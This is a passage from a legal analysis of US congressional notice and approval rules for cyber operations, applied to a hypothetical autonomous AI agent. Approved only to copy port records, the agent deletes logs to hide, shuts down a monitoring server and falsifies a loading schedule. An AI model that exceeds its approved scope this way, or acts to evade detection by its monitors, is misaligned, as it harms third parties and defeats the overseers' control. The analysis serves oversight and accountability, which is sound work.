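The deadline is uncertain too, because it runs from the operation, and an agent may keep working long after it has done damage. If the whole port operation ends at hour 70, notice is due by hour 118, which is 66 hours after the cargo stopped. If the shutdown counts as an operation of its own, notice is due by hour 100. When an agent stays in a network for months, counting from the end of the whole operation could delay notice for months. Section 395 defines a sensitive operation as an "action", which gives the committees some basis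 for insisting that the shutdown be counted separately.

The estimates are harder to make for an agent than for a conventional tool. A planner who considers only the order to slow a database will give a low rating, while one who considers everything the agent's permissions allow, including shutting down other machines, may give a high one. Section 395 doesn't prescribe a method, and the department that makes the estimate must also send the notice if the rating is medium. This arrangement can produce low ratings even when everyone acts in good faith.

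### Preparation and the 48-hour notice

Salahudin Ali argued in 2019 that section 395 mostly does not apply to preparatory operations. Congress amended the definition in December 2019 and replaced it in January 2021, so his argument needs checking against the current text.

Some of the current wording seems to fit preparation very well. An intruder who leaves a backdoor in a foreign port risks detection, and the United States can lose a valuable source of intelligence if the backdoor is discovered. Either risk can meet a threshold. The 2019 amendment also covered more defensive operations, which had previously counted only if they took place outside the Defense Department's own networks and aimed to defeat an ongoing or imminent threat.

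But the thresholds matter only if the operation "is intended to achieve a cyber effect". Ali's conclusion still seems right for most preparation that changes little on the target, however risky it is. Congress expressly included "associated preparatory actions" in the definition in section 394 but not in section 395, and US doctrine counts enabling steps as collection. Two arguments for covering preparation have some force, though the difference in wording counts against both. Section 395 does not specify when the effect must occur, and the backdoor's purpose is a later effect. Installing a backdoor could also count as an effect in itself, because it alters the target.

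The defense committees should still hear about such operations, but later. Section 394 requires the Secretary to brief them on "any military activities or operations in cyberspace" from the previous quarter, including clandestine ones. A backdoor that Cyber Command plants in early January might not come up in a briefing until April.

### The other notices

Section 484 of Title 10 requires the quarterly briefing, which covers offensive operations and significant defensive ones. This duty has the widest reach of the military duties because it does not depend on a risk rating, but the volume of operations weakens it. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, or about 2,000 a quarter, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Many of those were defensive or supported other commands, and not all would need individual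 discussion. Still, an unexpected shutdown at a foreign port could easily get only a line in a summary, or be left out because the people preparing the briefing don't know about it.

Section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers cyber weapons. Each quarter, the Secretary must send the defense committees the combined results of the military's reviews of whether these capabilities are legal under international law. The Secretary must also notify the committees in writing within 48 hours after the military uses an approved capability as a weapon. This notice requirement has no risk threshold and also applies in wartime, so it can cover an operation that section 395 does not. It has the same exceptions as section 395 for training exercises and covert action.

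The 48-hour notice in section 396 applies to a capability that a military department "has approved" for use as a weapon after legal review. A department might never submit a collection agent for that review, since nobody means to use it as a weapon. If the agent then disables a server, section 396 appears to require no notice, although the planned use of a reviewed tool for the same purpose would require it. Reviewing any agent with permissions that let it destroy data, whatever its assigned task, would reduce the problem, but an accidental shutdown might still not count as "use as a weapon".

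Section 130f is the older counterpart of section 395 for operations outside computer networks. It requires written notice to the defense committees within 48 hours of a "sensitive military operation". That term mainly covers missions to kill or capture people outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict, and certain operations in self-defence or in defence of partners. The port operation would not normally qualify. But if an agent switched off the harbour lights to help soldiers seize an arms dealer, the raid could require notice under section 130f, and switching off the lights might separately require notice under section 395.

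Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a President who sends armed forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate within 48 hours. The same rule covers sending forces into a situation where circumstances clearly show that hostilities are imminent, and some deployments of combat-equipped forces to foreign territory. Once a report on hostilities is due, the President generally has 60 days to end the involvement unless Congress authorises it, with up to 30 more if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

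This scheme is hard to apply to a cyber operation. The operators may never leave Maryland, and it is hard to say that anyone has introduced armed forces into a port when only software is there. The Resolution also does not define "hostilities." Copying records or delaying one ship would almost certainly not count, but a disruption that led to shooting between the two countries' navies could require a report about the forces at sea. Sections 394, 395 and 396 do not change the Resolution, so a notice under one of them does not replace a presidential report.

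The table sets out the military duties as they stand.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 395 | A sensitive military cyber operation | Congressional defense committees | Promptly, and within 48 hours after the operation |
| Section 395, leaks | Unauthorised disclosure of a sensitive military cyber operation | Congressional defense committees | Immediately if practicable; written notice within 48 hours of any oral notice |
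| Section 396, use | Use as a weapon of a cyber capability approved for that purpose | Congressional defense committees | Promptly, and within 48 hours after the use |
| Section 396, reviews | Legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons | Congressional defense committees | Every quarter |
| Sections 394 and 484 | Military cyber operations in the previous quarter, including clandestine ones | Congressional defense committees | Quarterly briefing |
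| Section 130f | A sensitive military operation, mainly to kill or capture outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict | Congressional defense committees | Promptly, and within 48 hours after the operation |
| War Powers Resolution | Armed forces introduced into actual or imminent hostilities, and some combat-equipped deployments | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Within 48 hours after the introduction |

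## Which actions turn collection into an attack

Officials must decide what kind of activity each of the agent's actions was before they can apply the covert action rules or the 48-hour notice. The main public text that defines both spying and attacking in networks is the White House memorandum of 12 August 2026 on hacking by private companies. Its wording is useful here by analogy, although it does not set the rules for the NSA's or Cyber Command's own operations. It also covers only criminal groups, so a foreign port would not normally be a permitted target.

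### Two definitions that overlap

The memorandum defines a "Cyber Surveillance Operation" as activity in networks "for the primary purpose of collecting information or intelligence", without the owner's authorisation and "with the intent to remain undetected". The information may include anything useful for a later attack. The definition also covers actions "essential and inherent to enabling" the surveillance, such as manipulation or temporary disruption that is "not intended to cause physical effects or ..." of infrastructure.

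A "Cyber Effects Operation" is activity that "results in the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation, or destruction" of information systems or networks, the information on them, or infrastructure they control.

A single action can count as both surveillance and an effects operation, because surveillance is defined by its purpose and an effects operation by its results. An intruder who edits a configuration file to keep reading email, for example, is collecting information but has also manipulated a system. SC Media's *Trump allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against criminals* (2026) notes that surveillance missions under the memorandum may disrupt systems. The memorandum has no rule for which label prevails. The most sensible reading is that steps essential to collection remain surveillance, because otherwise nearly every intrusion would be an effects operation,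 leaving the surveillance category almost empty.

The memorandum's definition of an effects operation uses the word "results" and does not mention intent, so a shutdown that an agent causes by accident counts as an effect. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026), a law firm's summary, paraphrases the definition as activity "intended to" manipulate or disrupt, which would exclude an accidental shutdown.

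### How much an agent could do as surveillance

Under this wording, the port agent could break in, steal an administrator's password, create an account for itself and silence an antivirus alert, even if it had approval only for surveillance. It could also copy the crane controllers' settings, even if they were useful only for a future attack. It could probably restart a server at night when nobody was using it.

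Planting an attack tool is harder to justify as collection. The definition covers gathering information for later effects operations, and a dormant program that can stop the cranes is not information. A backdoor is ambiguous because the agent may need it to keep copying data, but a saboteur could also use it later.

The main limit on the agent is the phrase "essential and inherent", and what that phrase allows depends on how the operators worded the task. An agent ordered to copy one month's cargo records can finish and leave, but if the orders are to track arms shipments with no end date, almost any step that prolongs its access starts to look essential. If the agent disabled an alarm it could have avoided by waiting an hour, the disabling was not essential, but an overseer will know this only if somebody can reconstruct that waiting was an option.

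The word "temporary" restricts the agent less than it seems to. The memorandum sets no maximum duration, so a disruption that lasts a week is temporary, as is one that lasts six hours. Grammatically, the word applies to disruption and perhaps not to manipulation, so a permanent change to a file might still qualify as surveillance.

The hardest words to apply are "not intended". A human operator who turns off a server knows what she is doing and can be asked about it by a lawyer, but when an agent turns it off, perhaps no person intended anything. Read literally, the exception would cover more disruptions the less the operators understood their agent, which can't be what the drafters wanted. As with the primary purpose exception, it makes more sense to treat officials as intending any disruption that tests had led them to expect.

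### Purpose, effect and command

A single test would be simpler than this close reading. Existing rules suggest three candidates: what the operation is for, what it does to the target, and who is in command. In the port example they give these answers:

| Test | Hour 30: agent deletes log entries | Hour 52: agent shuts down a server | Hour 70: agent alters a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the official who approved the operation | Collection | Collection | Collection |
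| Effect, using the memorandum's literal wording | Effects operation | Effects operation | Effects operation |
| Who is in command | Same as at launch | Same as at launch | Same as at launch |

Each test classifies all three events the same way, so none of them can show where collection becomes an attack or distinguish a routine deletion from a deliberate delay to someone's cargo.

The purpose test matches the statutory primary purpose exception and has the same weakness, because the official's purpose stays the same when the agent's plan changes. The model's written reasons for each step do not solve this, since they can be incomplete or wrong. They would also tend to support classifying every step as collection, because each one, however disruptive, was a means of getting more records.

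The effect test relies on evidence that investigators can check, such as a stopped server or a late ship, rather than guesses about what an official was thinking. Taken literally, though, it is too broad. Routine spying also changes the target, so the test could place the shift in the first hour of almost any intrusion. Its result also comes only after the agent has been launched, too late for officials who needed it to decide on approval. The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance, since changing one line of a loading schedule delays a ship for two days, while wiping an unused test machine may affect nobody.

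The command test is the easiest to apply, because it is clear at launch whether an intelligence agency or a military commander is in charge. But the chain of command does not change when an agent starts altering data without orders.

The August memorandum shows that the command test can be unclear even when people make all the decisions. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, notes that the Justice and Homeland Security Departments, which supervise the companies, do not fit neatly under Title 10 or Title 50. The FBI and Homeland Security's intelligence office have Title 50 authorities, but neither has Title 10 authority, and some of the planned work looks more like law enforcement than work under either title. CSIS also asks which congressional committees would oversee it. *Navigating the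 New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, compares the approval process to the one for military operations under NSPM-13. Similar operations can therefore go through similar approvals in quite different chains of command.

### Four questions about each action

A more useful procedure examines the agent's actions one at a time and draws on both purpose and effect. Who was in command still matters for deciding which rules apply, but it does not help to classify the action. For every action that did more than read or copy, the overseer asks four questions in this order:

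1. **What changed in the target system?** The overseer compares files, settings, accounts and running programs before and after. If the only change is an unavoidable trace, such as a record of the login, the action is collection and the other questions are unnecessary.
2. **Did the agent need the change for access or concealment?** It did if the copying would otherwise have failed or come to light, and if no smaller change would have been enough.
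3. **What did the change do to users?** Users include everyone who relies on whatever the system controls, such as crane drivers and the owners of cargo. The agent's own log will seldom show this, so the overseer needs evidence from elsewhere.
4. **What was the change for?** A good check is whether the step would have worked if everyone at the port had ignored it. Deleting a log entry hides an intruder best when nobody reacts. A false loading schedule achieves nothing unless dockers follow it, so its purpose is to influence what they do, even if the final aim is information.

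The harm comes before the purpose in this order so that the overseer writes it down before hearing a justification for it.

An action is collection if the agent needed the change it made, users lost little or nothing, and the action did not depend on changing anyone's behaviour. It is an effects operation if it was meant to work by disrupting or misleading users, or if users lost something through a change the agent did not need. An unneeded change that harms nobody exceeds the approved scope but is hard to call an attack. If the only use of such a change is to make a later attack possible, it is preparation of the environment.

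That leaves one kind of action in dispute, a change that the agent needed for access or concealment but that accidentally harmed users. The overseer should record the harm separately from what officials knew and intended, because some legal duties depend on the result and others on the intent.

The procedure can misclassify activity if the overseer divides it too finely. An agent might delay a ship through ten edits to different records, each trivial on its own. The overseer should group actions that served a single step in the agent's plan and classify their combined result.

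### The three events at the port

Assume that the monitoring server could have detected the agent and that the agent shut it down for that reason. The answers are then as follows:

| Question | Hour 30: log entries | Hour 52: monitoring server | Hour 70: loading schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Some entries disappeared permanently | The server stopped | One entry became false |
| Did the agent need it? | Yes, if the entries would have exposed it | Perhaps, if there was no quieter way to stay hidden | No, it already had access to the records |
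| What did users lose? | Part of the port's record of the intrusion | Six hours of cargo handling | Two days for one shipment |
| What was it for? | Hiding | Hiding | Keeping a ship in port |
| Classification | Collection | Disputed | Effects operation |

Deleting the logs fairly clearly did not turn the collection into an attack, even though the port permanently lost information and the memorandum's list of effects includes "destruction" of information. Spies routinely delete logs, as the Russian campaign against logistics firms showed, and a government that called this an attack would have to treat much of its own spying the same way. The answer would change if the deleted entries also served another purpose, for example as the customs office's only record of which containers it had inspected.

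The altered schedule is also a clear case. Falsifying a schedule is not an inherent part of copying one, since the agent could read every record in the network without doing it. The agency's lawyer may still argue that the primary purpose exception applies, but that argument concerns whether the operation needed a finding, not whether falsifying the entry was collection.

Whether the server shutdown was collection or an attack is disputed. It could count as collection because the agent was hiding, the disruption was temporary, and no official wanted to stop the cargo. However, the agent disabled the server deliberately, and only the wider stoppage was unexpected. Turning off a server affects its usability, so the memorandum's exception for enabling steps may not cover the shutdown. But the memorandum does not define "infrastructure", and a lawyer could argue that one monitoring machine is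 too minor to count.

The operators' prior knowledge and the time they learned of the stoppage could also settle the question. If the agent's earlier scan of the network had shown that cargo handling depended on the server, and the operators had read the scan, they could hardly call the stoppage unforeseen. The cargo stopped at hour 52 and moved again at hour 58. If the operators learned of the stoppage at hour 53 and left the server off to protect the agent, they themselves chose to disrupt the port for the remaining five hours.

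The time of the shift therefore depends on whether an overseer is looking for serious harm or for intent to interfere. The agent first seriously harmed the port's users at hour 52 and first set out to interfere with them at hour 70. The overseer should record both times.

### The programme for private companies

The memorandum's programme also has a way to handle operations that exceed their approval. Its targets are foreign groups behind crimes that, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026), include ransomware, phishing and impersonation scams. The programme excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or work wholly under its direction.

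WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026) describes how a company gets approval for an operation. The company drafts a proposal using threat information from other firms or public agencies, and submits it to the National Coordination Center, a federal body for homeland security operations. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, review the proposal and must give written approval and direction before the company acts. The memorandum calls for standard templates for surveillance and effects packages, so officials will probably have to classify an operation as surveillance or effects before launch. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

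The memorandum gives companies no power of their own to hack anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarises a panel at which Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said the memorandum cannot override the laws on hacking and electronic surveillance. He added that companies are protected only while they follow the government's directions and use no discretion of their own. This is a problem for a company that uses an autonomous agent, because the agent is useful for choosing steps that nobody specified. If the written direction is to copy a gang's payment records and the agent shuts down a server, the company may lose its protection even though no employee decided to shut the server down.

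The two directors may not approve operations that result in "Critical Outcomes", which are actions likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum does not address whether the President could authorise such an operation in some other way. Because the test is "likely", the directors might still be able to approve an agent that has a small chance of causing a fatal crane accident. However, a company must notify the Center immediately once it reasonably believes that an approved operation "may" have a Critical Outcome, which is a lower threshold. The notice clause does not itself order the company to stop.

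Under a separate clause, the operating procedures must ensure that a company stops if it discovers activity "exceeding the parameters and restrictions" of the approved operation. The company must also carry out minimisation, which normally means limiting what it keeps and shares about Americans. It must immediately notify the Center, which informs the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples all concern wrong targets, such as a computer in the United States, but the general wording would also cover an unapproved kind of action against the right target.

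This stop-and-report duty suits agents better than the two definitions because it depends on the approved parameters, not on the difference between surveillance and effects. Nobody would have to decide whether the server shutdown at hour 52 was an attack. If the approval covered only copying, the shutdown exceeded it, and the operators would have to stop. Stopping at any time in the next 18 hours would also have prevented the false schedule.

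However, the duty begins only when the company "discovers" the problem, so a company that reads its agent's logs once a day could miss a great deal. A vaguely worded package also contains few parameters for an agent to exceed. Even a precise package can be hard to apply when it is unclear whether the target is criminal or state-run. CSIS notes that criminal and state hackers overlap, especially in Russia, and that separating them could take months of intelligence work. An agent can take only seconds to follow a connection from a gang's server to one that a foreign intelligence service uses.

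The memorandum does not mention AI agents. It refers to automation only once, directing the Center to use it to "streamline Program elements", which seems to mean the government's own administration. Crowell & Moring interpret this more broadly, as encouragement to automate, and warn that autonomous tools make an operation more likely to exceed its approved parameters. The company could then forfeit its bond or face lawsuits "at machine speed". Lawsuits are a real risk because criminals often route their traffic through uninvolved people's computers, and the memorandum does not appear to protect companies from civil claims.

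The programme's operating procedures may determine whether a company is allowed to use an agent at all, and how precisely a package must describe the agent's permitted steps. The executive directors had 60 days to establish them, until 11 October 2026 according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. No procedures appear to be public as of early December 2026, though they could exist in secret, since the workflow has to conform to a classified annex. If they do not exist, the programme cannot properly have started, because the directors may approve only operations that comply with them.

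### Use of force and armed attack

The international-law terms in the definition of Critical Outcomes set a much higher threshold than the memorandum's definition of an effects operation. The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against each other and recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The International Court of Justice treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, while the United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Governments have no agreed list of cyber operations that count as a use of force or an armed attack. They commonly compare an operation's scale and effects with those of a physical attack.

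None of the three events at the port comes close to a use of force. Nobody was hurt, no equipment broke, and the cargo moved again within hours or days. If the shutdown had made a crane drop a container on a group of dockers, whether it was a use of force would be a serious question. An operation that falls short of force may still violate other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, and governments disagree about how those rules apply to networks. Whether the operation broke any of these rules does not determine who in Washington had to approve it or be told about it.

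The law of armed conflict also defines "attack" differently, as an act of violence against an adversary. That law would govern the port operation only if the two countries were already at war. Armed forces would then have to direct attacks only at military targets, and lawyers would have to decide whether data can be a target.

The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a November 2025 workshop that members of the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy organised. Some participants argued that AI does not widen the range of possible effects of a cyber operation, so existing law is generally sufficient. Others thought the technology was changing too fast for firm conclusions. The overall conclusion was that AI makes no difference in kind that would challenge the existing rules. On that view, lawyers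 should judge a shutdown caused by an agent against the same thresholds as one caused by a person.

The participants did not settle whether data counts as an "object" that the law of armed conflict protects. If it does not, an agent could falsify a civilian port's schedule in wartime without attacking any object, as long as this had no physical effects. If it does, the schedule has the same protection as other civilian property. Some experts would protect only "essential" data, which might include the loading schedule but not old log entries. The Lieber Institute's account calls this distinction impractical, partly because it is hard to tell when data stops being essential.

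The workshop also considered when a commander can reasonably act on an AI system's output without checking it. On common interpretations of the law, this may sometimes be reasonable in a fast-moving operation because there is less time for precautions. Participants worried that people would also skip the checks when they had time for them. Urgency would be a poor excuse at the port, where the agent worked for 70 hours and no battle was under way.

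Malware that uses generative AI to rewrite its own code may have effects that are hard to predict, and the available testing methods often do little to reduce the uncertainty. This makes the limit on Critical Outcomes hard to apply to an agent, because the executive directors have to judge what is likely before they sign.

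## Deciding which rules govern after the shift, and who must be told

The approval that launched the port agent covered only copying, but at hour 70 the agent falsified the loading schedule, which was an effects operation. The organisation running the agent stays under its own rules, because a program cannot move an operation from one department to another. However, its approval does not cover an effect that the approving official never considered. Without separate authority, falsifying the schedule was unauthorised. Duties to inform Congress are generally cumulative, so telling one committee does not satisfy a duty to tell another.

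Lawyers could contest each part of that answer, and their arguments come from an older dispute about Title 10 and Title 50.

### The dispute over Title 10 and Title 50

Leon Panetta, CIA director during the bin Laden raid, called it a "title 50" operation despite its military chain of command. Chesney (2012), in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, treats the raid as an example of convergence. The CIA had taken up killing and the armed forces spying, and the same operation could carry either label. The rules on approval and notice depend on clear lines between collection, covert action and military activity, and Chesney argues that convergence has exposed those lines as incoherent. He considers cyber operations especially hard to classify in advance.

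Government lawyers had trouble with the question too. Chesney cites a 2010 press report that the CIA claimed certain online attacks as covert action while the military claimed them as counterterrorism. A draft Justice Department opinion from that year avoided deciding whether network attacks outside war zones were covert. Congressional committees have also disagreed about oversight. In 2003 the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to extend its oversight to some secret military operations, but the Pentagon and the armed services committees of both chambers blocked it.

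In *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, Wall (2011), a former legal adviser to a US special operations command, blames Congress for most of the confusion. Wall argues that both titles give powers to the Secretary of Defense and support each other. A lawyer who asks which title applies is usually asking which congressional committee will hear about the operation. Watford, an Army lawyer, largely agrees in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, and compares classifying an unused implant to having to declare a Swiss Army knife only a knife, only a screwdriver or only a pair of scissors.

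All three writers assume that a person eventually chooses whether to spy or attack. At the port nobody made that choice, which weakens some of their arguments more than others.

### The case for continuing under the original authority

One position is that the original authority continues because the mission and the chain of command have not changed. Wall's test supports this position. An activity is an intelligence activity if part of the intelligence community carries it out "in response to tasking" from the Director of National Intelligence. If the tasking came from the Secretary of Defense, it is a military operation or a military intelligence activity, even when intelligence agency personnel carry it out. The test does not depend on what happens inside the target network. The port agent had the same tasking at hour 70 as at hour 0, so under this test the same rules applied.

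The test is easy to use at launch, and nobody has to reclassify an operation whenever a file changes. Wall points out that a cyber operation may have to collect, analyse and act almost simultaneously, and that one government hacker might find an enemy network and degrade it within seconds. A rule that changed the responsible department during those seconds would not work. People also cause unplanned effects without changing who oversees them. If a patrol boat on a surveillance mission hits a fishing boat in fog, its crew still answers to the navy.

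But tasking only identifies the responsible organisation and does not establish what that organisation may do. Wall's own explanation of the term "authorities" supports this, because he writes that a commander must determine whether he has statutory or delegated authority for an activity before conducting it.

The phrase "in response to tasking" also fits the port case poorly. The agency tasked the agent with copying records, and falsifying a schedule was a response to that order only in the sense that it served the same goal. If that were enough, an official could gain almost unlimited powers by setting a goal and letting software choose the means.

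### The case for treating the effect as a new operation

Other lawyers would say that the false schedule was a separate operation and needed its own authority. The history of the collection exception partly supports them. In 1974 Congress required a presidential finding for CIA operations abroad except those intended "solely" to obtain intelligence. According to Chesney, officials and committees in practice asked only whether collection was the primary purpose, and the 1991 law adopted that looser standard. He doubts that one purpose can always sensibly be called primary when the same act both collects information and influences events. Congress accepted mixed purposes, but nothing in this history suggests that it meant to exempt every act of interference that helps intelligence collection.

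In a 1990 report, a Senate committee explained that a measure to protect an operation's security would not qualify for the exception covering such measures if it could substantially change a foreign government's thinking or actions in ways beyond the normal aims of counterintelligence. On that reading, a step taken only to hide could lose its exemption because of its impact. This matters most for the server shutdown at hour 52. However, committee reports do not bind courts or presidents, and later reports on the same legislation changed other parts of the explanation.

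Approval rules also exist to make someone think before the government acts. Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, explains that the finding requirement makes the President personally accountable, which gives an administration a reason to reject reckless proposals. The requirement also led to a review in which other departments, such as State, can object. If approval to collect intelligence also covered an attack, the attack could go ahead without review by anyone who understands shipping or diplomacy.

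This position goes too far if it treats every unplanned effect as a new operation. The six-hour stoppage at hour 52 resulted from the agent's attempt to hide, and it would be strange to say that an agency had conducted a separate operation without knowing it. If all of an agency's accidents counted as illegal covert actions, it would also have a strong reason not to look for them.

The argument is strongest once someone knows about the false schedule. If the operators notice it at hour 75 and leave it in place, they need the same authority they would have needed for a planned delay.

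### The case for applying both sets of rules

Another option is to apply both sets of rules and tell both groups of committees. Watford argues that a military cyber operation can be both a traditional military activity and intelligence collection. He quotes West, who thinks cyber operations could count as covert action, intelligence operations, traditional military activities, "or all of the above".

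The best legal support for this position is that an exception to the covert action rules does not exempt an operation from other rules. Watford acknowledges that classifying an operation as a traditional military activity would not necessarily remove the other notice duties attached to intelligence work, although officials have not interpreted the classification that way in practice. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that the Defense Department labeled activities as preparation wherever they had "the slightest nexus" to a theoretical future operation, and that those activities then often escaped the committee's scrutiny. Telling both groups would remove the advantage of choosing one label over the other.

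It would also spread secrets less widely than one might expect, because the committees share members. DeVine notes that the House Intelligence Committee includes a member from each House defense committee, and that the Senate has a similar arrangement for both parties.

Wall and Watford both object to double reporting. Wall reads the law as giving the armed services committees exclusive oversight of Title 10 operations, while Watford proposes changing the rules to give those committees oversight of all collection under military command. They have a point about the committees' leverage over the military, because the committees authorise its budget and, in the Senate, handle the promotion of senior officers. But since Wall wrote, Congress has enacted sections 395 and 396, which expressly preserve the National Security Act's reporting requirements.

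Approvals cannot be combined in the same way as notices. If an operation had to satisfy both approval rules, the military would again need a finding for operations that Congress exempted in 2018. If either approval were enough, officials could rely on whichever one they already had. Even the notices cannot be fully combined, because section 395 exempts covert action.

### What is left when nobody chose the effect

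Arguments from intent are weakest when an agent chooses the step. Wall distinguishes spying from attacking by the sponsor's intent, and he compares the problem to telling a warning shot from the start of a battle, where the shooter knows which it is even if the people under fire do not. At hour 70 the agent chose the step, so no one in the shooter's position knew whether it was spying or an attack.

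The chain of command still identifies the organisation responsible for the step. Limits on permission also still apply, because the scope of an approval does not depend on what anyone intended later. Reporting duties that depend on events continue to apply too. For example, intelligence agencies must report significant failures, and an agent falsifying a foreign port's records without permission is a failure whether or not anyone intended it.

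An overseer should first establish who ran the agent, then check whether an approval given before the shift covered that kind of target and effect, and only then work out which notices the event required. This order makes it harder for an agency to start with a convenient label and derive everything else from it.

### The false schedule under four operators

The consequences at hour 70 depend heavily on who runs the agent. The contractor version uses slightly different facts because the August 2026 programme for private companies covers only foreign criminal groups. In that version, a ransomware gang controls a freight firm at the port, and the agent alters the firm's loading schedule.

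| Who runs the agent | Approval held | Approval missing | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Agency approval to collect signals intelligence | A finding that names the NSA, if the step was covert action | Both intelligence committees and the Intelligence Oversight Board | Committees: promptly if the step was illegal; otherwise generally 14 days after the agency decides that it is reportable |
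| CIA | Agency approval to collect intelligence | A finding that covers delaying cargo, unless the CIA already has one | Both intelligence committees, and the Board if the step may have been unlawful | As for the NSA; under an existing finding, written notice of any significant undertaking, normally in advance |
| Cyber Command | A military order to copy records | An order that permits effects on the port | Congressional defense committees | 48 hours if a commander adopts the effect and section 395 applies; otherwise the quarterly briefing |
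| Contractor | Written approval of a surveillance operation from the two executive directors | Their written approval of an effects operation | The National Coordination Center, which informs the Justice Department | Immediately after discovery |

The NSA is in the weakest position because covert action normally belongs to the CIA. Even if the NSA's lawyers show that the primary purpose exception applies and no finding was needed, the agent still acted outside its approved scope, and the NSA may still have to report a significant failure.

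The CIA may already have the missing approval. The false schedule was authorised if the 2018 finding on cyber operations covers delays to arms shipments and an officer with delegated power approved such a step before hour 70. The overseer needs to read both the finding and the delegation, since permission for officers to choose operations may not let software choose them.

Cyber Command does not need the President's approval to delay an arms shipment if the Secretary of Defense has the power to approve it. Congress has removed doubts about Cyber Command's legal authority to act against a few targets. Chesney's essay on military cyber operations describes section 1642 of the 2019 defense authorisation act, which allows proportional action against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran during an active and systematic campaign of cyberattacks on the United States. The President or the Secretary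 must first determine that such a campaign is under way and which country is responsible. Delaying an arms shipment would not obviously disrupt or deter such a campaign, even at a port in one of those countries.

For other targets, presidents rely on their constitutional powers. Chesney explains that the Justice Department considers congressional authorisation necessary only for operations that amount to "war", a test that depends heavily on the danger to American troops. Altering a schedule would fall far short of war, so the problem at Cyber Command is that nobody in the chain of command approved the effect.

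Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that Congress learns about military cyber operations through a quarterly briefing. This omits the 48-hour notice in section 395, but it is nearly accurate for unintended effects, which usually fall outside that section. If the copied records also served national intelligence needs, the intelligence committees may be entitled to a report as well.

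The contractor's duty to stop and tell the Center is the clearest, while the duty to tell Congress is the least clear. The Judiciary committees normally oversee the Justice Department, but the intelligence committees have a claim if the operation is an intelligence activity. The contractor may also have carried out covert action, since in Wall's account, work by outsiders on the government's behalf and under its control counts as government activity. The covert action rules exempt traditional law enforcement by government agencies and "routine support" for it, but falsifying a foreign firm's records is hard to describe as either.

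### One general in charge of two organisations

The comparison assumes that the NSA and Cyber Command are separate, although one officer runs both. Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026) reports that General Rudd took over both posts on 20 March 2026. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that he still held them in mid-September, when the NSA was starting a rapid reorganisation and it was unclear how this would change its relationship with Cyber Command. A 2016 law bars the Defense Department from separating the posts until its leaders certify that this would not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's effectiveness.

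Suppose the NSA runs the port agent and its operators tell the general about the false schedule at hour 75. As a military commander, he may have delegated power to disrupt foreign networks, but a military order signed then could not cover the alteration itself, because the agent was working for the NSA and no military authority had approved the effect. To keep the ship waiting under military authority from then on, he would have to order Cyber Command to take over the access, and his delegated power would have to extend to this port and this effect. The defense committees would then be owed whatever notice a planned military delay requires.

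The two organisations have procedures for this problem. Chesney reported in 2012 that many people who worked for both had been trained to keep their actions for one distinct from their actions for the other, even when the actions might be identical. General Keith Alexander, the first officer to lead both, told senators that each organisation would have its own mission, authorities and oversight. An agent that runs on shared equipment keeps its work for each organisation separate only if its operators set it up that way, for example by giving it different accounts and instructions for each.

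Watford warns that an operator could determine the category, and therefore the oversight, by choosing among several accurate labels. An overseer can guard against this by relying on records from before hour 70, such as the tasking order and the budget that paid for the operation.

But the general cannot divide his knowledge between the two posts. If he learns as NSA director that the ship is waiting and then uses the delay in a military plan, Cyber Command can hardly call the delay unintended.

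### What to do after an unapproved shift

The operators should first stop the agent, but the false schedule will remain in the port's system. Leaving it there would be a choice to prolong the delay, while correcting it would mean changing the port's data again without approval. Correcting it is easier to justify because it ends the interference, and restoring a true record is hard to describe as an attempt to influence conditions abroad. A person should make the correction, on the orders of an official with the power to approve it, because the agent could take another unexpected step if it repaired its own work.

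Before anyone restarts or updates the system, the operators should also save copies of the agent's logs, instructions, memory and permissions, and record which version of the model was running. Because part of the port's own logs are gone, these copies may be the only evidence of what happened.

Officials should next classify each action by what changed, whether the agent needed the change, whom the change harmed and what it was for. The lawyer who approved the launch should not do this alone, because that lawyer has an interest in finding that every action was collection. If officials disagree, they should record both views.

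Reporting can begin before anyone has decided which rules govern. The first reports go to people inside the executive branch, and most duties to make those reports depend on suspicion rather than a settled legal conclusion.

### Reports of unlawful or questionable activity

Under Executive Order 12333, the head of an intelligence agency must report to the Intelligence Oversight Board any intelligence activity that the agency has reason to believe may be unlawful or contrary to an executive order or presidential directive. The Board, a small committee of presidential advisers from outside the government, alerts the President to problems that the agencies or the Attorney General are not handling adequately.

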